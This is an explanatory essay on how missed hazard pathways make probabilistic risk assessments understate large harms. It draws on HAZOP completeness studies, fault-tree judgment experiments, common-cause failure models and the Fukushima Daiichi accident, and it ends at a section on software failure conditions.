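# How incomplete hazard identification should affect risk estimates for large harms

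## What hazard identification does and what it can leave out

Risk assessment means estimating how likely an activity is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Engineers apply it to nuclear reactors, chemical plants and spacecraft, and regulators use the results when deciding whether to license a plant or allow a change to it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI systems.

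Risk assessors begin with hazard identification, the search for hazards and harm pathways, and then estimate their probabilities. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a store of toxic material, a fault or a natural event. A harm pathway is a sequence of events and conditions that leads from a hazard to a harm; engineers usually call it a scenario. Assessors can add up only the pathways they found, so a pathway they missed contributes nothing to the total, however likely or severe it is. Engineers have long known this, and statisticians, psychologists and philosophers have also studied how to deal with it.

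### How an assessment is built

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the pathways to harm, estimate the probability of each and add them up. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? It traces the framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer and names the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first comprehensive application to nuclear plants. The framework let analysts consider a wide range of accidents and give each a probability, so they no longer had to divide accidents into "credible" ones, which they studied, and "incredible" ones, which they ignored. Contrary to the prevailing view, the 1975 study found that a small pipe break could contribute more to the overall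 risk than the large break that plants had to be designed to withstand.

Suppose a company wants to build a facility, the first of its type, to store a toxic liquefied gas near a city. The harm in question is a release large enough to kill many thousands of people.

To find the pathways, the company might start with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry. A team of people who know the design goes through it section by section and asks what would happen if each process variable (flow, pressure, temperature, level) departed from its intended value, using short guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". At the filling line, "more level" leads the team to an overfilled tank, and they write down what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards are in place. The resulting list has no probabilities, and what it covers depends a good deal on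 who is on the team. Reactor analysts can also work from standing checklists. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), an NRC report better known as NUREG-1855, includes one that ranges from aircraft impacts and hurricanes to falling satellites and the zebra mussels that can collect on a water intake.

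The analysts then trace what could follow from each starting event. The NRC's *Event tree* entry describes a diagram that begins with a challenge to normal operation and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Every branch ends in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. Suppose overfilling begins at the facility once in 25 years on average. The operator's alarm and the automatic shut-off each fail 1 time in 100, and the outer containment fails to hold the gas 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, the branch on which everything fails has a yearly probability of 1/25 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, which is 4 in 10 million.

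The failure probability for the shut-off comes from a second diagram, a fault tree. According to the NRC's *Fault tree* entry, this diagram starts from the failure of a system and works back to the equipment faults and operator errors that could produce it, connecting them with AND and OR. Each system along the top of the event tree is the starting point of a fault tree, according to the NRC's *Top event* entry. Suppose the shut-off fails if its valve sticks (3 times in 400) OR if both of its level gauges fail. Each gauge fails 1 time in 20. An AND multiplies the probabilities of independent failures, so if the gauges are independent, both fail 1 time in 400. An OR roughly adds probabilities when they are small, so the shut-off fails about 4 times in 400, which is the 1 in 100 used in the event tree.

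The other three pathways on the list are corrosion of the tank (3 in 10 million per year), a heavy load dropped on the pipework (2 in 10 million) and an earthquake (1 in 10 million). The four probabilities add up to one in a million per year. This total is the modelled risk, the probability of harm through the pathways that the assessment includes.

### Uncertainty in the parameters, the model and the list

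Drouin and colleagues first set randomness aside. Even someone who knew everything about a pump could not name the day it will fail, and the probabilities in the model already account for that. They sort the remaining uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into the calculation. Serious failures are rare and data on them are thin, so the 1 in 100 figure for the alarm might be 1 in 30 or 1 in 300. Analysts put a probability distribution on each input and carry the distributions through to the total. Siu and colleagues give the example of a reactor whose yearly frequency of core damage has a 5th percentile of one in a million and a 95th percentile of one in 10,000. With the skewed distribution they assume, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the long upper tail raises the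 mean to 2.7 in 100,000. NRC guidance emphasises the mean when comparing a plant with the agency's acceptance guidelines, so parameter uncertainty has some effect on the decision.

Model uncertainty arises when analysts could represent some part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* gives the example of two computer codes that simulate the melting of a reactor core but differ on matters such as how far solid debris can block a flow path. Both perform well against the available data, which are too limited to decide between them. According to Drouin and colleagues, analysts usually choose one approach and then test how much the result changes under another.

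Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about whether an assessment covers everything that contributes to the risk. Even a wide band around an estimate does not allow for this uncertainty. Analysts compute the band from the pathways on their list, so it would be just as wide if the list left out half the risk.

### Deliberate omissions, unknown omissions and underappreciated risks

Some omissions are deliberate. A hazard may lie outside the chosen scope. Drouin and colleagues mention plants that have no earthquake assessment and models that leave out accidents during shutdown. Analysts may also judge a contributor negligible, or the field may have no agreed method for it, as with the effects of ageing and of organisational factors. Since analysts can name what they left out, they can check whether it matters. For example, they can rule out avalanches for a plant in the middle of a desert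 because none could reach it. For fires in one area of the plant, they can take the highest credible frequency, assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there and give no credit for fire suppression. If the estimated risk is still tiny, they can drop those fires from the model with some confidence.

A deliberate omission can be a large one. Analysts knew that nuclear reactors shut down, but they did not usually model accidents during shutdown and low-power operation. Siu and colleagues recount that a French study, published around 1990, found that the frequency of core damage during these periods could, under some conditions, be comparable to the frequency at full power. The NRC then sponsored analyses of two American plants, and specialists in many countries now accept that an assessment needs to consider these periods.

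Pathways that nobody thought of are harder to deal with, because an analyst cannot put an upper limit on something they have not thought of. Drouin and colleagues therefore restrict their screening methods to omissions that analysts know exist. Siu and colleagues concede that no practical method of engineering analysis can guarantee finding every important scenario, and they warn against treating a scenario's absence as a judgement that it is impossible. They write that the thousands of accident sequences in a reactor assessment reduce the incompleteness but do not eliminate it. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis describes the method as resting on a complete set of "known failure scenarios", which leaves out any scenario that nobody has identified.

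Deliberate and unknown omissions are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Drouin and colleagues' list of "known" omissions includes mechanisms that nobody has recognised, which seem to belong with the unknown ones.

Analysts can also identify a pathway but set its probability or severity too low. The risk from such a pathway is called underappreciated risk, a term from work on systems whose designers must show that the probability of a catastrophic accident lies below some threshold. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016) proposes a margin to cover the difference between known and actual risks. It attributes that difference to risks that nobody knew of at the time and risks whose importance nobody fully understood. One margin can cover both, but only an underappreciated pathway already has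 an entry in the sum that better data can correct.

Some real failures are hard to classify as either unidentified hazards or underappreciated risks. The NRC course illustrates completeness uncertainty with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where prolonged exposure to concentrated boric acid severely damaged the head of the reactor vessel. It explains that engineers can miss an important way for a material to degrade if they fail to identify the full range of conditions it will meet. But the course also describes cases in which engineers had identified boric acid leaks and badly underestimated how fast the acid would corrode the steel, which looks more like an underappreciated risk. The distinction matters when counting past failures, because a count that mixes the two kinds will overstate how much hazard identification missed.

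### What the one-in-a-million figure does not cover

The facility's event tree multiplied the probability that the alarm fails by the probability that the shut-off fails, which assumes the two failures are independent. Suppose that both safeguards depend on one power supply, and that the supply is down during 1 overfilling in 1,000. The power cut is then a common cause, meaning one event or condition that makes several safeguards fail together. It also creates a combined pathway, which is a harm pathway that needs two or more conditions together, each of which may look harmless alone. A power cut when nobody is filling the tank, for example, does no damage. The chance that both safeguards fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. This raises the yearly probability of a release through overfilling from 0.4 to 4.4 in a million, and the total for the facility from one to five in a million.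 If the team did not think of the shared supply, their report still gives one in a million.

In general, let M be the modelled risk and U the omitted risk, the probability of harm through pathways that the assessment does not include. When both are small, the full risk R is very nearly

R = M + U.

For the facility, M is one in a million per year. R is barely higher than M if U is one in 100 million, but about a hundred times M if U is one in 10,000. The calculation of M gives no reason to prefer either value of U. A less careful search would have produced a lower, more reassuring figure, because every pathway found adds to the sum. A team that overlooked the earthquake would have reported 9 in 10 million. How well the team searched is evidence about U, but the total doesn't show this, so a reader has to examine how the team worked.

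The published figure can also be too high. Drouin and colleagues mention models that give no credit to a reactor's main feedwater system, and leaving out a safeguard makes the modelled risk too high. Siu and colleagues observe that early assessments used expert judgement to estimate how often initiating events occur, and that these estimates were higher than later statistical ones. An estimate of the full risk therefore has to allow for errors in M, which can go in either direction, and for U, which can only add to the total.

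U measures the possibility that the release comes about by a pathway other than the four. Philosophers and statisticians use the term "catch-all" for the proposition that something not on the list of stated possibilities is true. They disagree about whether anyone can sensibly give it a probability.

How much the one-in-a-million estimate should change depends on how often careful investigations miss pathways and how much risk the missed pathways carry. How much conduct should change is a separate question. Suppose the regulator would accept a risk of up to one in 100,000 per year. The facility then has a tenfold safety margin, the gap between the modelled risk and the highest acceptable risk. An allowance for omissions might use up a little of this margin or far exceed it. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown omissions out of the calculation and address them through safety margins and similar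 means. A regulator might go further and appeal to a precautionary principle, which is any rule that calls for protective action against a serious possible harm before its probability is well established. The regulator could then demand a second containment or refuse the licence without waiting for a revised estimate.

The size of a correction to the risk estimate does not determine whether anyone should act differently. A fivefold increase would leave the facility under the regulator's limit and might not change the decision. But a back-up battery for the alarm costs so little that the company might as well fit one even if the estimate barely changes.

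## How often careful investigations miss harm pathways

Process safety engineers roughly estimate that a HAZOP review, which uses the guide-word method described above, commonly finds only half of the important scenarios. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, attribute figures of this size to studies in which researchers checked after an incident whether the scenario had been predicted. Their abstract does not name these studies, and the closest published studies measured rather different things.

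### Where the figure of one half comes from

The study closest to this question is Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988). They collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a databank, then judged which contributors to these events an analyst would have identified by applying HAZOP or three other methods to the whole plant. They judged that an analyst would have identified 55% of the contributors overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

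Suokas and Pyy judged what the methods could have found rather than what real reviews had found. They also had the accident descriptions when they made those judgments, and they counted contributors to accidents rather than whole pathways. Suokas's earlier dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared independent analyses of the same object and found obvious gaps. It attributes many of them to the search method, because guide words prompt people to think of causes but do not generate a complete list as an algorithm might.

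A Danish project came closer to testing a real review. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, followed a methanol distillation unit from the first drawings to start-up. The HAZOP found 35% of the roughly 200 hazards that an analyst could have identified from the drawings. The team then went through the operating procedure step by step and asked what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late or on the wrong object. That raised the share to 99%. Staff found about 20 more hazards only when they checked and tested the finished plant. Both percentages are calculated on the assumption that no hazards remained undiscovered.

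The HAZOP scored low because the operating procedures were not available when the team did it, so they had little reason to ask about a valve left open from the previous step. Preparation also mattered. An earlier HAZOP of a related design recorded 9 disturbances on the equipment the two plants shared. The later one used a printed checklist of causes and recorded 19, although the team could also draw on what they had learned the first time.

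MacGregor's *Results Matter* compared three HAZOPs from the oil and gas industry with a rival method that MacGregor promotes, in which analysts follow the flow through the plant and imagine each component failing in turn. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes, 49% as many as the 1,682 listed using the rival method. But each method found causes that the other missed. In the largest comparison, 95 causes appeared only in the HAZOP and 1,024 only in the rival analysis. The 49% therefore doesn't measure the share of all pathways that the HAZOPs found, and its similarity to the Finnish 55% is probably a coincidence.

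### Eight teams and one separator

Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator*, gave eight Indonesian HAZOP teams the same drawing of a separator, a pressure vessel that divides the output of oil and gas wells into gas, liquid hydrocarbons and water. To score the teams, three process safety experts compiled a reference list of scenarios. They started from a table of abnormal conditions in pressure vessels and their possible causes in API RP 14C, an American Petroleum Institute standard for offshore safety systems. They dropped the entries that did not apply and worked out the rest in detail until they agreed on 54 scenarios. A team's completeness was the share of these scenarios for which its worksheets recorded both the cause and the consequence.

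The eight teams each recorded between 13 and 19 of the 54 scenarios (24.1% to 35.2%), with a mean of 29.2%. Every team recognized that a blocked outlet could raise the pressure in the vessel too far, but none recorded a leak from corrosion or erosion, or any scenario involving excessively high or low temperature. The 54 scenarios fall into 18 combinations of an abnormal condition and a type of cause, and no team recorded any scenario from eight of these combinations. A ninth team might well have missed them too, which makes it hard to estimate the missing pathways from the overlap between teams. Teams with more experienced facilitators tended to do better (R² = 0.676), though eight teams is a small sample for a correlation.

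The 29% figure is probably too harsh, because many of the 54 scenarios share a starting event. For example, mistakenly closing a manual valve at the water pump's outlet appears four times, with different consequences or in different parts of the plant. A team that listed it once could still be marked as missing the other three. But the reference list may also have gaps, which would make the scores too generous. Mukharror and colleagues note that their result is slightly higher than the 22% they attribute to the Danish distillation study, but the summary in Taylor and colleagues' report gives 35% for that study.

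Some practitioners think well-run reviews do much better than this. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of HAZOPs, claims that such reviews find nearly all major accident scenarios. It blames missed scenarios on clients who did not agree to a study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. It also says that 70–80% of major accidents happen during these non-routine periods. If both claims are right, a review of normal operation alone could find nearly all the scenarios within its scope and still miss most of the risk.

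### Counting missed pathways and weighing them

Taylor and colleagues defined completeness as either the proportion of potential risk sources that an analysis finds or the proportion of the actual risk that it finds, measured by expected loss. The percentages above are all based on counts, but an assessor needs the second measure to correct a risk estimate.

The share of pathways an investigation misses can differ greatly from the share of risk it misses. Suppose ten separate pathways lead to the same harm and each is half as probable as the one before. The most likely pathway carries about half of the total risk, and the five least likely together carry about 3%. The full risk is therefore about twice the estimate of a team that misses only the most likely pathway, but only about 3% above the estimate of a team that misses the five least likely.

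More generally, let p be the probability of a pathway and d the chance that a team finds it. The expected omitted risk is the sum of p × (1 − d) over all pathways. If d is one half for every pathway, teams will omit half the risk on average. If d varies but still averages one half across pathways, teams will omit less than half the risk when likely pathways are easier to find, and more when likely pathways are harder to find.

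Likely pathways should be easier to identify because they have often happened before, so they appear in checklists and in the memories of the people in the room. The separator exercise partly supports this. Mukharror and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Bellamy in which overpressure accounted for 45.2% of the direct causes of pressure vessel failure, and overpressure from a blocked outlet was the one combination that every team found. But no team recorded corrosion, a familiar cause of leaks. Companies often manage corrosion through separate inspection programmes, so the teams may have left it out on purpose, but an assessor who adds up the pathways in the teams' worksheets would still omit it.

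MacGregor's comparison also suggests that many missed items matter little. In the largest case, the rival method produced more than twice as many causes as the HAZOP but only about a third more recommendations. The difference in recommendations might have been larger if the company had not already acted on some of the HAZOP's advice. MacGregor guesses that one in ten missed causes could lead to a release and that one in ten of those lacks adequate safeguards. By that estimate, about 1% of missed causes are serious and unprotected, which is still about 32 causes in one facilitator's reviews in a single year.

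Teams can leave out safeguards as well as causes, and omitting safeguards raises the modelled risk instead of lowering it. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (Mukharror et al., 2025) compared the worksheets of 16 reviews with the plant drawings and found that the worksheets contained from 12% to 83% of the safeguards.

When people find a pathway, they usually do something about it, which increases the missed pathways' share of the remaining risk. For the team that found the five most likely pathways out of ten, the five it missed carried 3% of the risk. If the company then makes each pathway the team found a hundred times less probable, the missed five carry about 76% of the remaining risk. Their share would rise less if some of the new safeguards also worked against the missed pathways, as an outer containment would. Published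 estimates normally describe a plant with its safeguards in place, so an omission that looked trivial in the original design can account for most of the remaining risk.

### Accidents and hindsight

Accident records have an advantage over checklists because they already weight pathways by probability, since likely pathways cause more accidents than unlikely ones. If someone collected every accident at a large group of plants with hazard reviews and checked each one against the plant's review, the share that came through unlisted pathways would be an estimate of the share of risk the reviews omitted.

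The existing studies fall well short of this. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) drew on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. According to MacGregor's summary, it covered 21 serious incidents that killed 39 people, and the most common shortcoming in the hazard reviews was failure to identify credible causes. Missed pathways evidently include some that kill people, which is evidence against the comforting version of the ten-pathway example. But the Board chooses which incidents to investigate, and its files do not record how many reviews found everything important.

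Some of the plants may not have had a hazard review. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, describes a study of 68 Board investigations in which only about 40% of the incidents occurred in processes covered by the federal process safety rule, which requires a hazard analysis. Mukharror and colleagues cite a 2017 dissertation by Alshethry that links incomplete scenarios to 52.5% of incidents, but this figure includes cases where nobody had done a hazard analysis, so it does not measure how often careful reviews fail.

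Hindsight makes the classification even harder. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, found that people who knew an event's outcome judged that outcome more probable than people who did not, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. An investigator who has just read about an explosion may therefore think that any competent team would have foreseen it. This would inflate the share of contributors that a method is judged able to identify in a study like that of Suokas and Pyy, and it can make a reasonable omission look careless in an inquiry into a real review.

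After an accident, a vague entry in a hazard review can look like a prediction. During the last days of testing at a Danish distillation unit, staff discovered that a single fault in the controller could open the kettle's bottom valve at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the problem earlier in a general form, but the note on their action sheet was ambiguous and they never fully solved it. If the valve had opened a year later, one investigator could have called this a missed pathway, while another could have cited the action sheet and called it an underappreciated risk. Comparing accident rates with earlier predictions avoids this difficulty because nobody has to decide what the review had listed.

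The accident evidence fits neither extreme of the ten-pathway example. Teams seem good at finding the most familiar failures of equipment in normal operation. They are worse at finding failures that involve human error, maintenance or start-up. Pasman and Rogers observe in *HAZOP* that accidents often occur during non-routine work such as start-ups and shutdowns. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the missed half of the pathways carries only a few per cent of the risk, but the studies do not support any particular percentage.

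### Whether people notice that a list is incomplete

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people who read an incomplete assessment sense that something is missing and mentally add to the total. They showed people a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems", and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some people saw the full tree, while others saw it with three of the named branches removed. The average answers, in per cent, were as follows.

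| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26 | 43 | removed |
| Starting system | 20 | removed | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5 | removed | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |

When a branch is removed from the tree, its failures belong under "all other problems". Going by the answers of people who saw the full tree, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen to 47% in the first shortened tree and 61% in the second, but it rose to only 14% and 23%. People spread most of the removed branches' share over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, so knowing about cars was not enough to prevent it.

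Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description calls up a certain amount of evidence, which they called its support. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Breaking a broad description into named parts, which they called unpacking, brings to mind possibilities that people had overlooked or gives them more weight, so support tends to rise. In one of their studies, people put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When people judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, the three answers came to 73%. "All other problems" is about as thoroughly packed as a description can be, so on this theory it will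 receive too little weight.

Later experiments found similar effects among professionals. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, replicated the fault-tree result with hospitality managers who judged why a restaurant might fail. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked doctors about a patient with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses gave a 50% probability to everything else. Doctors who saw three more named diagnoses gave those three and the remainder a total of 69%.

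The explanation for this effect is less settled than the effect itself. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that people may reinterpret the remaining branches. Someone who sees no ignition branch might reasonably put an ignition fault under "other engine problems" without having forgotten it. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the listed options and then adjust too little. An even share is 14% with the full tree's seven branches and 25% with a shortened tree's four. That would explain why the estimates for "all other problems" rose, but not by enough. It would also mean that an analyst could change experts' estimates just by drawing the tree with more or fewer branches.

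Unpacking a category into examples can also lower its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, asked people to judge the whole of an unpacked description at once. Typical examples made little difference, and unusual ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The pathways missing from a good hazard review are likely to be unusual ones, so prompting experts with a few examples to correct for omissions could lead them to give "all other pathways" a lower probability than they would have given unprompted.

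## Harm pathways made of several conditions together

The toxic gas facility might withstand a power cut or an overfilled tank alone, yet release its gas if both happen at once. Studies of hazard reviews mostly count single causes, so they provide little evidence of how many combined pathways the reviews miss.

### Why combinations are easy to miss

Suppose the facility's review team lists 40 conditions that might matter, such as a power cut, a gauge out for repair, a frozen drain and an operator working their first night shift. These conditions form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2) and 9,880 groups of three. If the team spent one minute on each combination, it would need 13 hours for the pairs, about four working weeks for the groups of three and about nine months for the groups of four. The order of events can also matter, and three events can happen in six orders.

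The team also can't combine conditions it never listed, so a search that misses some single conditions will miss a larger share of the combinations. If the team found 30 of the 40 conditions (75%), it could form only 56% of the possible pairs and 41% of the triples. If it found 20 (50%), it could form only 24% of the pairs and 12% of the triples.

Most reviews don't search systematically for combinations. A HAZOP team examines one section of the plant and one process variable at a time. Specialists also divide the work by type of hazard, with one group analysing earthquakes and another floods. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, warn that these separate analyses may miss effects that arise when hazards act together. A year after the Fukushima accident, experts at the *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric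 Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) still listed the poor treatment of fires and floods caused by earthquakes among the weaknesses of earthquake assessments.

Teams can also miss a harmful combination of conditions by ruling out one of them. For example, a team that considers only what a power cut does by itself might rule it out as harmless.

Fault trees partly solve this problem, because a computer can search them for every set of component failures that would disable a system. Benjamin and colleagues consider such methods generally effective when failures spread through connections that engineers designed, but typically ineffective when parts affect each other in ways that have little to do with the design. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured the edge of a wing. Engineers had not designed the insulation and the wing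 to interact, and testing the two separately tends not to reveal such an interaction. Test flights of the whole vehicle could reveal it, but they cost too much to repeat often enough to show that its probability is low.

### Why most combinations add little risk

Large numbers of combinations don't by themselves imply a large omitted risk. Most of the 9,880 triples are harmless, and a triple that contains an already harmful pair may add nothing new. A rough estimate of the risk from combinations of k conditions is

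C(n, k) × h × qᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conditions from n, h is the share of those combinations that cause harm, and q is the probability that any one condition is present. The formula assumes that the conditions are independent and equally likely.

Suppose each of the 40 conditions is present 1% of the time. There are about 13 times as many triples as pairs, but each triple is 100 times less likely. If the same share of pairs and triples is harmful, the triples carry only about an eighth as much risk as the pairs. Groups of four carry less than a tenth as much as the triples. A team that checked only the pairs would therefore miss little of the risk, even though it left thousands of larger combinations unchecked.

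The result changes if the conditions are common. If each is present 10% of the time, the triples carry about 1.3 times as much risk as the pairs. Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) warn in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* that analysts who concentrate on extreme floods can overlook an "uncommon combination of non-uncommon events". Inspections of American nuclear plants after Fukushima showed that floods well below the level the plants were designed for could add significant risk if the seals around pipes and cables also failed.

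The estimate can also be far too low if the conditions share a cause, if the parts of a system interact so strongly that many combinations are harmful, or if faults go unnoticed for a long time.

### Shared causes and the beta-factor model

Engineers often install two safeguards so that one can fail without causing harm. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. But two pumps of the same make, in the same room and maintained by the same mechanic, can fail for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such shared causes can defeat the purpose of having a spare.

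The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It attributes a fraction β of each safeguard's failures to common causes that disable both, and treats the rest as independent. If each safeguard fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q at 1 in 1,000 and β at one tenth, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. Both safeguards therefore fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the independent calculation implies. Even a tiny β matters because the independent term depends on Q squared, which is much smaller than Q. If only 1 failure in 1,000 has a common cause, the chance of a double failure doubles.

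A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. Three independent safeguards would fail together once in a billion demands, but the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables all three, so the estimate stays at about once in 10,000 demands. Some real causes disable only two of the three, so more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, estimate separately how often failures involve one, two or more components.

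It is often hard to decide which components might share a cause. According to the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the agency's plant models usually group only duplicate components within a single system, because the industry collects its failure data that way. The models leave out common causes that affect similar valves or breakers in different systems, because including them would make the groups too large and complex. The NRC calls this approach "nonconservative", meaning it can make the risk look too low.

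Using two different designs makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. In 1998, the seal packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven backup feedwater pumps at one American reactor. The NRC advises against modelling this kind of shared failure explicitly, because data are so scarce that the estimate would be very uncertain. It also warns that applying the usual common-cause figures to diesel generators at neighbouring reactors, as some models do, can overstate the chance that all the generators fail together.

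### The accident at Fukushima Daiichi

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, one earthquake caused most of the conditions in a combined pathway. Three of the plant's six reactors were running when it struck on 11 March 2011. They shut down automatically, but the earthquake also cut off the plant's outside power. Nuclear fuel still gives off heat after a reactor shuts down, so the cooling systems needed electricity. The emergency diesel generators started. Siu and colleagues describe the staff's response up to this point as relatively calm and guided by procedures.

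The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. Seawater flooded most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power, while debris damaged the seawater pumps that carried heat away. The plant could have coped with the loss of either outside power or the generators, but several reactors had lost both, which engineers call a station blackout. Some also lost battery power, and staff had to connect car batteries to read important instruments.

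The accident procedures at Fukushima Daiichi assumed that only one reactor would be in trouble, that the batteries and communications would work, and that the main power supply would be available or soon return. Trucks with mobile generators began to arrive about six hours after the blackout, but workers did not finish the first connection, to a system at Unit 2, until the following afternoon. Minutes later, hydrogen exploded at Unit 1 and damaged the new equipment. Unit 2's core began to suffer damage more than three days after the earthquake, and outside power took more than nine days to return.

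Engineers had foreseen many of these conditions separately. Bensi and colleagues note that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study identified station blackout as a potentially significant part of the risk from nuclear plants. In 1999, a storm cut off outside power to the Blayais plant in France, and waves on top of a high tide then flooded it. Risk analysts still generally discounted external floods before 2011, according to Siu and colleagues. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, but the company had not raised the plant's defences to match by the time of the accident. The risk of flooding was therefore more underappreciated than unknown, although it was probably harder to foresee how trouble at one reactor would hamper work at another.

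Assuming that conditions are independent can greatly understate how often they occur together. Suppose a plant loses outside power for one day every 20 years, and a tsunami floods its generators once in 1,000 years. An analyst who treats these events as independent would expect them to fall on the same day about once in 7 million years. But a nearby earthquake large enough to cause such a tsunami would probably also bring down the power lines, so the true frequency is close to once in 1,000 years.

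In 2016, Siu and colleagues judged that treating related hazards comprehensively was still beyond normal practice, though analysts could use simpler methods such as upper limits. Related hazards can strike at different times. At Blayais, the wind came before the flood, and at Fukushima, aftershocks and new tsunami warnings repeatedly interrupted recovery work.

### Whether strongly interacting systems make accidents inevitable

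The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will produce combinations of conditions nobody foresaw, however careful their designers are. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in hidden or unplanned ways, so operators may not understand what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, so trouble can spread before anyone stops it. Perrow considered nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled. He considered dams tightly coupled but fairly simple, and universities complex but loosely coupled, since most problems there can wait.

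Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Closed valves blocked the backup cooling water, a relief valve stuck open, and a misleading control room light led operators to think it had closed. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they followed from the structure of the system, not because they happened often. He also argued that adding safeguards does not always make a system safer, because they can create new interactions.

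Charles Perrow's argument is a good reason to expect gaps in an assessment of a complex, tightly coupled system, but it doesn't give the probability of an accident. Critics, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, have complained that Perrow defined complexity and coupling too loosely. If nobody can measure these properties before an accident, it is easy to decide afterwards that the system had them.

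Research on high-reliability organisations suggests a different response. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant that seemed to operate with very few serious accidents. They attributed these records to constant training, staff who checked each other's work and reported small errors, and letting the people with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency. An organisation like this may not need to foresee every combination of conditions, because its staff can notice an unfamiliar problem and stop it early.

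Evidence from the American telephone network gives this view some support. Kuhn (1997) found that software errors caused only 2% of the network's downtime, despite its complexity and heavy reliance on software, and that human intervention was one key to its reliability. But mistakes by telephone company staff caused 14% of the downtime.

A good safety record is also weak evidence about rare combinations. An organisation that has a disaster once every 200 years on average has an 86% chance of getting through any 30-year period without one. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes a series of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, which had an apparently excellent safety record.

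At Fukushima, staff at Units 5 and 6 installed temporary pumps to remove heat, and those reactors did not melt down. Staff at Units 1 to 3 also improvised, but did not restore adequate cooling before the cores melted. The loss of power, instruments and communications had both damaged the plant and made it much harder to rescue. An assessor should therefore give credit for a skilled crew only after asking whether the accident would leave them enough time, information and equipment to act.

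### How many conditions software failures need

The best counts of how many conditions a failure needs come from software. For example, a router might fail only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate, which makes two conditions. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and elsewhere have counted the conditions behind many such failures.

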